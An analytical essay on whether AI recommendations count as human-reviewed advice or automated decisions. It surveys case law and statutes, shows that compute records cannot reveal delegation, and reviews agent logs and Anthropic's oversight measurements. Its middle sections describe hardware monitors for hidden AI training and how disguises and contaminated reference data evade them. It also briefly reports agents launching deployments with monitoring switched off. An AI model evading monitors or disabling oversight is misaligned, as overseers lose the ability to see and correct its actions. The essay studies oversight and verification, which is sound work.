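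The holding covers a score when the lender "draws strongly" on it, so whether a score counts as a decision depends on how the lender uses it. This supports premise 1. Suppose SCHUFA calculates a score of 82 for OQ and sends it to two banks. Bank X refuses everyone below 85 without looking further, while Bank Y reads her payslips and treats the score as one fact among several. SCHUFA's calculation amounts to a decision at Bank X and to advice at Bank Y. If Bank Y later adopted Bank X's cut-off, the calculation would amount to a decision there too, even though SCHUFA had changed nothing.

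Even within a single bank, a score can be a decision for some applicants and advice about others. For example, the bank may refuse everyone who scores below 85 but send the rest to a loan officer, who considers the score and turns some of them down because of their debts.

In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot welcomes the ruling but doubts that it is workable. The GDPR requires a company to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, so SCHUFA would have to know how a lender will use a score before calculating it. Landlords, employers and insurers use credit scores too, and each may treat them differently.

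SCHUFA's likely objection, that it is being held responsible for other companies' habits, seems fair. But it could ask lenders how they use the scores or write conditions into its contracts, and only SCHUFA can explain the calculation to OQ. The judges gave that last point as a reason for their reading, so whether the score counted as a decision depended partly on who could explain it. A lender that calculated its own scores could explain them itself.

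It is also unclear what counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. The judges took the answer from the German court's question and findings, and they set no threshold. If a bank refuses almost everyone with a low score, its staff may simply be following the score, or they may be checking each file and finding that people with low scores really are bad risks. The bank has handed its decisions to SCHUFA only in the first case, but the refusals look the same in both, for the same reasons that override rates are hard to interpret.

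Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to guess, but Bank Y's advice would also become a decision. The view that merely selecting an option counts as deciding has the same problem. Genicot also points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone uses the scores. American consumers can therefore get that explanation without anyone having to settle who decided.

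### A letter nobody had thought about

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An official spoke to both of them and then typed some details into a program that produced letters from templates. The letter, dated 8 December 2014, said the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, including interest. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid in full and on time. The office later said he still owed most of the interest.

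The official testified that he had not read the letter before it went out and could not explain how the sentence about interest got into it. He had meant to give Pintarich time to pay the tax itself while the office considered the interest. A note he made at the time supported his account. He also thought, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to cancel such a large sum.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the letter appeared to offer what Pintarich thought it did. Two of them still ruled against him because nobody at the tax office had reached a conclusion about the interest. HWL Ebsworth's *The ATO and when a decision is not a decision* summarises their test as requiring both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion.

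Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He argued that an official could not disown an apparent decision simply by saying he had meant something else. If a typist had got the official's dictated letter wrong and he had signed it without checking, it would still have been his decision. Kerr accepted that some documents don't count as decisions, such as a tax demand from a dog catcher, who has no authority over tax. But this official had the authority and was handling the case, and Pintarich had no reason to doubt the letter.

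Kerr also thought the majority's test was becoming outdated. Australian departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and he wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". Some statutes address this directly. Under the Business Names Registration Act, for example, a decision made by a computer program can count as the agency's own. The majority thought situations like Pintarich's were unlikely to arise often. Kerr doubted this, and the growth of automated letters since then supports his doubts.

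Taken literally, the majority's test has the strange result that if an office had no caseworkers and its software refused a claim without anyone reaching a conclusion about it, the claimant would have no decision to challenge, unless a statute said otherwise. Office B is less clear. Its caseworker means to put the recommendation into effect when she clicks, and a court could treat that as a conclusion, however thin. The Australian official, by contrast, had reached no conclusion about the interest and believed the question was still open.

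In the planning case, Mr Justice Willis also asked whether the decision-maker had made up his own mind. He found that the housing minister had not, which freed the company from the refusal. In Australia, the same kind of finding meant that Pintarich lost a concession he had relied on. A finding that nobody thought about a case may therefore help the citizen or the state, depending on who wants the result to stand. Kerr's approach deals with this better. He would treat an unconsidered letter as a decision that stays in force until someone with an interest in the matter gets a court to set it aside. The recipient could then rely on the letter or challenge it, and the agency couldn't quietly drop it.

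### The words in the statutes

Courts can examine what a particular official did, but legislators have to choose wording that firms and agencies can apply to themselves in advance. Legislators have drawn the line between advice and decisions in quite different places.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A person's click, as in Office B, is not enough to take a decision outside that rule, according to guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018. The person's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and they need the authority and competence to change the result. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view of Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part little more than symbolic.

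In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The new text replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with conditions under which companies may make them. It also specified that a company can rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal kept the word "solely", so it changed the rules for automated decisions more than the test for what counts as one.

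Britain kept the word "solely" and defined it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act also now lets organisations make most significant decisions by automated means, provided that they tell people, let them comment and contest the result, and offer human intervention. The restrictions are tighter for sensitive data such as health records.

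California's privacy agency has set out what the human must do in the most detail. Its regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. That part applies to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An inspector would check for several of the same things in a careful review. But the regulations set no requirement for time spent on each review, so a business could formally comply by training its reviewers and then giving each of them 300 files a day.

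An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance by supplying a key factor in it. That would have applied to many lenders who rely on a score. The agency dropped the phrase in 2025, after objections from businesses and the state's governor. A separate set of California rules, on discrimination in employment, does cover systems that facilitate human decisions. The same ranking tool can therefore fall under one set of the state's rules but not the other.

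Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal agencies since 2020, covers any technology that "either assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers. An agency is therefore covered even if it uses the tool only for advice. It must assess the system's likely impact and publish the result, and it must meet stricter requirements for systems with greater impact.

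The table applies the four wordings to the two benefits offices, as though each law covered them.

| | Test | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | "solely" automated | Outside | Probably inside |
| UK, 2025 Act | No meaningful human involvement | Outside | Very probably inside |
| California privacy rules | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Outside | Inside |
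| Canada's directive | Assists or replaces human judgement | Inside | Inside |

Only Canada's wording lets an official classify the office without knowing what the caseworkers do. The drawback is that Office A has to do the paperwork too. What the caseworkers do also matters again later in the directive, which requires a human to make the final decision when a system has a high impact. Office B would say it meets that requirement.

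### When firms judge for themselves

New York City uses wording close to California's abandoned draft and leaves employers to apply it. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores, classifies or ranks candidates for a job or promotion, if the employer uses the result to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Employers that use such a tool must get an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

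The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" to cover only employers who rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer who gives a software score and an interview equal weight, but it does cover one who gives the score 51 per cent. Few recruiters work with percentages. A recruiter who glances at a score and then reads a CV couldn't say which mattered more, and there may be no answer if the score affects how she reads the CV.

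Employers also don't have to tell the city which tools they decided to leave out. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

Those numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might use it but have concluded that its recruiters make the decisions, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, which is what the paper's title refers to. The audits calculate a ratio comparing how often the software selects one group with how often it selects the most favoured group. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. Wright and colleagues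 suggest that employers' discretion may explain this too. An employer with a bad audit result would have a strong reason to reconsider whether the law covered its tool.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in the two years to June 2025, perhaps partly because complaints got lost. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about such tools, three-quarters never reached the right department. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

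The gap between 1 and 17 suggests that the department didn't look very hard, though the auditors could only call their findings potential violations. The law made an employer's duties depend on how its staff use an output, so to establish a violation, someone would have to find out how much weight the company's recruiters gave to the software. The law gave only the employer a way to do that. Candidates can't see how the software was used, which is probably why they rarely complain.

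The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) rejects the assumption that a decision isn't automated if a human supervises the system. If the person accepts an output mainly because it came from the system, the process is in effect automated. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS proposes starting from "a presumption of automation by default", so that the organisation treats the system as if it were acting alone.

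The paper explicitly offers no legal interpretation and does not claim that every recommendation system makes decisions. Its definition of "meaningful" oversight differs from the statutes' definitions because it requires the human's involvement to improve the decisions. The American probation officers whose overrides did not improve predictions would not meet this requirement. Under the British and Californian wordings, a person's involvement can be meaningful even if their judgment is wrong.

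A presumption like this would shift the burden of producing evidence to the employer. A New York employer that used a ranking tool would have to audit it unless the employer could show that its recruiters really did weigh other things. The presumption would not have helped Wright and colleagues explain why 373 employers had no audit on their websites, since some of those may use no such tool. To find out which ones do, the city would need employers to declare the tools they use, including the ones they believe only assist recruiters.

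## Why computing records look the same in both cases

If New York's employers had to declare their hiring tools, the city would know what software each company says it runs. A better-equipped inspector could check the computers themselves. But by premise 2 of the argument about the two benefits offices, a computing record depends only on the model, the input and the hardware, so it would not show her whether a company treats the output as advice or as a decision.

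### The argument in symbols

Let $f$ now stand for the model, $x$ for one application and $y$ for the recommendation:

$$y = f(x).$$

A caseworker then does something with the recommendation. Let $a$ be the outcome, such as a letter refusing the benefit, and let $z$ be whatever else she knows, such as what the claimant told her on the phone. Her way of working is a rule $g$ that turns the two into an outcome:

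$$a = g(y, z).$$

In Office B, $a$ equals $y$ whatever $z$ is. In Office A, some values of $z$ would lead the caseworker to an outcome other than $y$. Who settles the claim therefore depends on $g$.

The chips finish their work on an application when they return $y$. If $h$ is the hardware, the record $R$ is

$$R = \rho(f, x, h),$$

where $\rho$ is the method of recording. (A model that picks its words partly at random also needs the random numbers, but the caseworkers don't affect those.) The right-hand side contains neither $g$ nor $z$ nor $a$, so a change in how the caseworkers behave leaves $R$ as it was.

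The record is compatible with many rules besides those of Office A and Office B. If $y$ can only be "grant" or "refuse" and $z$ is a single yes-or-no fact, there are four combinations of $y$ and $z$. A rule assigns one of two outcomes to each combination, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible rules, all compatible with the same record. One is to follow the model every time, and another is to do the opposite every time. Under four others the recommendation makes no difference, as would happen if staff never opened the folder where the software puts its results.

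Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a belief, gives the same result in terms of probability. The inspector's odds after seeing the record are her earlier odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(A \mid R)}{P(B \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid A)}{P(R \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

If the record is equally likely in both offices, the likelihood ratio is 1. An inspector who starts out thinking there is a one in four chance that an office rubber-stamps the AI's output will still think so, however many of these records she collects.

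This assumes premise 3, since the ratio is 1 only if the staff's conduct doesn't affect the input. It also helps to suppose that both offices run all 10,000 applications overnight, before anyone arrives, so that the staff don't affect when the chips are busy. The current drawn would still vary somewhat between the two offices, but it would vary just as much between two nights in the same office.

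### Chips and power

A count of chips is the crudest record. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that the countries that make AI chips track them through the supply chain, so that nobody can stockpile many and declare few. Baker and colleagues would check the location and ownership of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction. The number and speed of an organisation's chips set an upper limit on the computing it could have done. Power meters help check what it says it did, because chips that draw more power than the declared work needs are probably doing something else too.

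The benefits offices need very little computing. Suppose each application and its recommendation come to 3,000 tokens, the word-pieces a language model reads and writes. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token, and Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 2 quadrillion operations a second, according to figures that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation. At that speed, one chip could process all 10,000 applications in about 35 minutes, or perhaps a few hours at realistic speeds.

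An office with no access to such chips can't have handed its claims to a model of this size, so a chip count can rule that out. But if Office A's caseworkers spend eight minutes reading each file, they need more than 1,300 hours for the whole batch, and none of that time uses an AI chip. The inspector would therefore find the same kind of chip in both offices, in use for the same short time.

### Training or running

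More detailed power readings can show what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of other work. Their classifier distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training stands out mainly because the chip briefly draws less power while updating the model's numbers, a step that probably depends more on memory speed than on calculation.

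An outside probe works without the operator's cooperation. Telemetry, the data a chip reports about itself, is cheaper, but the operator's software reads that data and could fake it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a telemetry classifier on 93 training workloads, 59 of which they had disguised as something else. Gargiulo and Kulp report that the classifier was right about 98 per cent of the time on average, but only 43 per cent on its hardest case.

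Both classifiers learn from examples of forbidden work, so an operator may beat them with a disguise that wasn't in the examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only the permitted work on an H200 and flagged whatever didn't resemble it. This check caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. But it can fail if the reference recording includes training. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the check completely missed one form of hidden training and gave no warning that anything was wrong.

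An inspector without access to the chips could meter the whole building's power use. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated data and found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. They have not yet tried the method on a real data centre. They warn that it detects a training-like rhythm and "does not establish that the computation is actually training". Running a model on a large batch of files can produce a similar rhythm, so an overnight job that involves no training might set off the alarm.

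The chips in both benefits offices are running a model, so a perfect classifier would give them the same label. Kimpson's check would flag neither office, because both do exactly the work they declared. Training a new classifier on correctly labeled power recordings from a thousand offices like A and a thousand like B would not help either. The recordings would contain no difference for it to learn, so it would do no better than chance.

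### Tokens, certificates and full text

A company that rents out a model usually bills by the token, and an inspector could ask to see the bill, which shows how heavily an office uses the model. If a manager says that staff consult it only on a few difficult claims, a bill for 30 million tokens shows that he is wrong. But an office where the output is advice and one where it is a decision would have the same bill. The inspector could divide it by the number of caseworkers to see how much each has to review, but any difference between the offices would then come from the staffing figures, which are evidence about the people rather than the computing.

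A bill doesn't prove which model produced the tokens. Baker and colleagues suggest using certificates to prove it. A security feature called secure boot makes a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could sign a statement that a particular model turned a particular input into a particular output. They doubt that today's chips are secure enough for this. The inspector could also repeat a random sample of the work on chips she trusts and compare the results. These can differ slightly even if nobody cheated, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. Baker and colleagues think this is fixable, for example by using whole-number arithmetic.

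If all of this works, the inspector has proof that the declared model returned "refuse" when given a claimant's file. The check would expose an office that had promised a carefully tested model and quietly used a cheaper one. But it would not show what the office did with the output, just as a notarised copy of an adviser's letter proves who wrote it and what it recommends, but not how the recipient responded. Office A and Office B would therefore have matching certificates for every claimant.

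The most complete record is the text of every input and output. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing it would add about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of running a large model. Privacy is the harder problem, since benefit claims contain medical and financial details. Baker and colleagues would let the inspector's software examine the text on chips that both sides have secured and report little more than a verdict. If people had to read intermediate results, the strictest arrangement the paper mentions is physically isolating volunteer auditors, an idea from a 2025 overview by Harack and others.

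With the full text, the inspector can read the recommendation for each claimant. If she is an expert on benefits law, she can also find the 200 that are wrong and calculate the model's error rate. But because the text stops at the recommendation, she can't calculate the override rate or the detection rate without comparing the recommendations with the letters the offices sent.

The input might include a standing instruction, such as "A caseworker will check your answer before anyone acts on it." Someone at the office wrote that sentence, just as someone wrote the staff handbook, so it doesn't show whether a caseworker actually checks. Both offices could send it to the model 10,000 times, even though it is true in only one of them.

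### What the proposals set out to check

None of these proposals is meant to show what people do with an output. Shavit's plan covers training. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model's numbers from their memory, and the developer would keep a transcript of the training, including the data and settings. An inspector could then check that the training described in the transcript would produce the saved numbers, and so enforce rules about how much computing went into a model, what data it learned from, or how well it does on a test.

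Shavit bases his design on the assumption that "rule violation depends only on the code that was run". This is reasonable for rules about training, but false for a rule that a caseworker must decide each claim, because both offices run the same code. He also notes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. He leaves the misuse of finished models out of scope, partly because people can run them on ordinary computers, which he thinks it would be unethical to police.

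The plan by Baker and colleagues does cover models in use. Their sample rules include requiring developers to filter a model's inputs or to share access to it with other countries. They consider the distinction between training and running a model "too coarse-grained" for most such rules, and it is even less adequate for delegation.

They don't promise to verify rules about other matters, such as who owns an AI company, but they say that some of their methods could help. For example, whistleblowers would be well placed to reveal whether most employees follow security practices that plainly affect their daily work. Reading files before approving a recommendation is also daily work, so whistleblowers at a benefits office could probably reveal whether staff do it, but the methods that involve chips would not help there.

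*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that most hardware mechanisms are designed for training, and that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing the computing used to run models. Such a framework would help with rules about which models run and for whom, but it wouldn't help tell the two offices apart, because it would still describe the computation.

### Limits on training and limits on delegation

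An inspector can check a rule from computing records alone only if any two situations with the same record get the same verdict:

$$R_1 = R_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{both comply or neither does}.$$

Complete computing records can show whether a training run broke a limit on its size. If a treaty forbids training runs of more than $10^{26}$ operations, a violation depends only on how many operations the chips performed, so two runs with the same complete record either both break the limit or both respect it. The records can't show whether an office followed a rule that a caseworker must decide each claim, because one office can comply and another not comply while their records are the same.

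A training run's size is also fixed once the run is over, whereas an office can start or stop delegating decisions to an AI without changing its computing. If Office B's manager hires twenty caseworkers and tells them to read the files, the office may be complying within a month. If he later emails them to say "just approve them", it may stop complying that afternoon, even though its chips are running the same workload as the night before.

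Shavit compares his plan to nuclear inspections. The same type of centrifuge can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, depending on how long it runs and how the operator sets it up. An inspector can tell which was made by testing a sample, because bomb-grade uranium is physically different. An inspector can't tell from an AI's output how it was used, because the word "refuse" is identical whether a caseworker studied it or accepted it without considering it.

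Hiding a training run also makes it less efficient. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent. Kimpson and colleagues found one that did not reduce speed, but in small-scale tests it needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result. They argue that the important question is whether an operator can hide training without losing much efficiency. An office that delegates its decisions has nothing to hide from a power meter, so it can evade one without any loss of efficiency.

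A treaty could use a rule about computing as a stand-in for a rule about delegation. As a precedent, Scher and Thiergart use limits on training size as a proxy for restrictions on dangerous AI, because it is not yet clear how to define dangerous development and deployment directly. A treaty could similarly forbid governments to run any AI model on benefit claims. An inspector with the full text could check compliance, but the rule would ban AI use in Office A as well as Office B. Canada's directive on automated decisions also covers both offices, but it regulates their AI use instead of banning it.

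### Reading the model's internals

Someone might object that even the full text omits the billions of calculations a model performs between reading an application and returning a recommendation. Researchers are learning to interpret some of these calculations, and an inspector who could follow the model's reasoning could perhaps tell whether it was giving advice or making a decision.

She might well learn useful things from the internals. They could show that the model refused a claimant because of her postcode, though the written explanation mentioned only her income. They could also show that it settled on "refuse" before considering the evidence, or that it chose its wording to discourage the caseworker from checking. A caseworker who knew any of this would probably trust the model less.

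But the internal calculations are also fixed by the model and the input. Call them $i = \iota(f, x)$. The inspector can add $i$ to her record, and the record will still be the same in both offices. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, makes the point general. It says that processing data can't add information about something else. If $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

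$$I(g;\, i) \le I(g;\, (f, x)).$$

The internals can't reveal more about the caseworkers' conduct than the model and the input already did. In the two offices, that is nothing.

Suppose the inspector found something inside the model that looked like a belief that its recommendation would be final. The model could have formed that belief only from its training or the text in front of it. Both are the same in the two offices, so the same belief would be true in Office B and false in Office A. The model's intentions would not show whether its output was advice or a decision either, since a model might intend to get its way in an office where the staff overrule it every day.

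Human advisers raise the same problem. In the dispute over the Klamath reservoirs, a perfect record of what the Fish and Wildlife Service's biologists were thinking would have shown which water levels they wanted and why, but not what the Bureau of Reclamation's staff risked by ignoring them. Justice Scalia found that risk in the statute.

The objection would be stronger if the model had learned from the caseworkers' corrections. Its parameters might then reflect how often they disagreed with it, and Office A's model would no longer be the same as Office B's.

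## When records do show something about human involvement

If caseworkers' corrections change the model, the third premise is false, because what people do with the outputs affects what later goes into the computer. The two benefits offices satisfied that premise because each ran its applications once, overnight, and nothing the staff did the next day went back in. Many organisations instead let people reply to the model, connect it to payment systems or retrain it on past cases. An inspector who reads their records may then learn something about what people did, too.

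### Agents that act through tools

An AI agent works in a loop. The model outputs a request to use a tool, such as "pay invoice 311, £420". Other software carries out the request, and the result goes back to the model as its next input. The record therefore includes what happened to the output. If the payment request is logged at 14:02:07 and the result "payment sent" at 14:02:08, nobody had time to study the invoice in between.

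Somebody may have reviewed the payments before or after they were made, and the log would still show a one-second gap. If a manager checked a list of invoices and told the agent to pay them, she decided the payments herself. The accounts department may also go through the payments every Friday and recover any made in error.

The tool's reply can mislead too. "Payment sent" may mean only that the payment is waiting for a clerk to release it by hand, or the agent may be connected to a test system. Anthropic had this problem in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws partly on data from its public API, the connection through which other firms' software sends work to Claude. Some agents appeared to be trading cryptocurrency, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades went through. It also believes many apparent data thefts were security tests.

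An inspector could avoid some of these mistakes by reading the orchestration code, the program that connects the model to its tools. Stein, Cihon and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, propose scoring this code for how much impact an agent can have and how much oversight it is under. They demonstrate the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents. Without running the agent, the inspector can see whether the code waits for a person before it makes a payment. She can't see what that person does before approving or rejecting the payment.

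She also needs a log that covers everything the agent did. Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its own agents had launched deployments with monitoring switched off.

### Replies, corrections and interruptions

In a conversation, a person's reaction to one output becomes part of the next input. If a caseworker asks a chat assistant, "Are you sure the savings limit is £16,000?", she has evidently read at least part of its answer. Sessions with a coding agent also record when the user approved a step, refused it or interrupted.

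Anthropic used such records to see how people's habits change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used the tool about ten times, so counting only approvals could make it look as though they had stopped supervising. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It argues that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

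That explanation is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always involve a judgement about the work. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by apparent reason. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in another 7 per cent, the user had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may simply set harder tasks, which need more input.

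The absence of an interruption is harder to interpret than an interruption, because a developer who watches every step and finds nothing wrong leaves the same log as one who isn't watching. People can also react in ways the log doesn't record, for example by pasting an answer into an email and rewriting it there.

In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati propose studying oversight through traces of this kind. They would record how much of a task a user hands over, what the user checks afterwards, and when the user takes back control. They have not yet built or tested the method. In the experiment that led to the proposal, 56 people from a technical university in Milan judged AI answers about short videos and said how they would handle a similar task. In 392 trials, they chose to use the AI and check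 its work 230 times, to reject its help 114 times, and to delegate fully 48 times. Even when they gave the AI the highest trust rating, they chose checking more often than full delegation, by 37 to 27. The study recorded only intentions, so it couldn't show how many participants would really have checked.

### Instructions about how an output will be used

An organisation usually sends a model standing instructions along with each case. A promise in them that a caseworker will check the answer doesn't show that anyone will, since Office B could send it too. But some instructions fit the output to the way it will be used. "Answer only GRANT or REFUSE, with no other text" suits a program that will read the answer and act on it, while "List the weakest points in your recommendation and the pages to check" suits a person who will review it. An office whose payment software expects a single word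 can't easily send the second instruction for show, because the longer answer would break the software.

Even a practical instruction shows only what the office designed the output for. One caseworker may see the single word on her screen and open the file anyway, while another may never read the list of weak points. An operator might also tell a model that its answer is final only because he hopes this will make it more careful.

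### How often a person seems to be involved

Anthropic used clues like these to estimate how often people are involved in agents' work. It sampled 998,481 tool calls at random from its public API and had Claude read each one in context, including the standing instructions and the conversation so far. By Claude's ratings, 73 per cent of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. About 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

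Anthropic checked some of Claude's ratings by hand. Claude was nearly always correct when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript may contain a person's message because the agent's job is to moderate it. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

These figures are upper bounds only on the human involvement that appears in the transcript. Anthropic acknowledges that its customers may have people review the work at a later stage that it can't observe. If an agent drafts replies to customers and a clerk edits each one before sending it, Claude could correctly find no person in the transcript, even though the clerk decides what every reply says. The share of actions that somebody reviews could therefore be above or below 73 per cent.

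The sample also counts tool calls instead of tasks or customers, so an agent that edits 500 files counts 500 times. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls. Human involvement appeared in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may set a disproportionate share of the complex tasks.

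Anthropic used a better check in a separate study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. A model read each transcript and classified the session, and the researchers compared the results with data that the software records automatically, such as whether any lines of code were added. This works for lines of code because the computer counts them, but the computer doesn't count the times a person thought about an output before approving it.

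### Overrides as training data

Office A might retrain its model every few months on the caseworkers' decisions. The training file would pair each recommendation with the final decision, so an inspector who obtained it could calculate the override rate without visiting the office.

She could also look at which recommendations the staff changed and judge those cases against the law. That would let her tell Office A from an Office B that rejects files at random, even if both report the same override rate. Without the files, she might still notice that Office A's model improved after each round of training and Office B's did not, although a better training method could produce the same improvement.

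The approved cases in the file are much less informative. If Office B's caseworkers approve all 10,000 recommendations, the file will mark every one as correct, including the 200 that are wrong. Training the model on this file would teach it to repeat its own mistakes. An engineer might still describe the file as 10,000 examples checked by humans, and the large number would look like evidence of careful review.

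Corrections may also come from outside the office, for example from a tribunal that hears claimants' appeals, a contractor who labels old cases, or another AI model. An inspector who assumed that the caseworkers had made these corrections would credit Office B with judgements its staff didn't make.

### More cases than the staff could read

Sometimes the number of cases is enough to show that people can't have reviewed them all. Let $N$ be the number of cases, $H$ the total minutes that staff have available, and $t$ the fewest minutes in which someone could form a judgement about a case. Staff can have reviewed at most $H/t$ cases, so the number they didn't review is at least

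$$N - \frac{H}{t}.$$

For example, the log shows that an office processed 10,000 applications in four weeks. Its five caseworkers each work 35 hours a week, which gives 700 hours over that period. If each file takes eight minutes to read, they could have read at most 5,250, so at least 4,750 applications went through unread. That assumes the caseworkers did nothing else. If they spent half their time on the phone to claimants, at least 7,375 went through unread.

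The result depends heavily on $t$. If half the claims need only a minute, perhaps because the claimants are too young for the benefit, the whole batch takes 45,000 minutes, or 750 hours. The caseworkers are then only 50 hours short, which they could cover by each working two and a half hours of overtime a week. An inspector who assumed eight minutes for every file would have accused them unfairly.

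The log supplies only $N$, so the inspector has to get $H$ from the payroll, which is human-side evidence. The calculation can't show that a well-staffed office reviewed its cases. Twenty caseworkers would have 2,800 hours, enough to read every file twice, but they might still approve every case without reading the file.

At the largest AI companies, the exact value of $t$ hardly matters. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the roughly 100,000 transcripts flagged at Anthropic each week first go through more automated review, and people see only the 50 or so highest-priority cases. Anthropic also says its system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. From this, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so reviewers see at most about one in a million. Even at ten seconds each, reading 50 million transcripts would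 take nearly 140,000 hours, the weekly work of about 3,500 full-time staff.

These figures cover only the review for dangerous behaviour on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An engineer who gives an agent a task may still read the code it returns. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more, so people must still be doing a good deal of it. The safety reviewers looked at only 50 transcripts, but other people may have looked at some of the rest.

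The same arithmetic can show how long reviewers would need to catch up after an incident. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, people would need almost two years to review them, though they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

### Measuring how much research Claude leads

Anthropic has also tried to measure delegation in its own research. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. For the first, it used the research institute Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level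 request while a person supervises.

Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work measured was fully autonomous. According to Mint, Anthropic built the measure from internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work by AI and the lack of a standard method.

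Slack messages mostly show the human side of the work. They record what staff asked for, argued about and changed, so they can reveal more about supervision than a list of tool calls can. Still, an engineer who studies a result for an hour and types "looks good" leaves the same message as one who types it without opening the result. Claude's ratings could also be wrong in either direction. It will understate how much it leads if it identifies human involvement where there is none, as it sometimes did with the tool calls, and overstate it if it gives itself too much credit.

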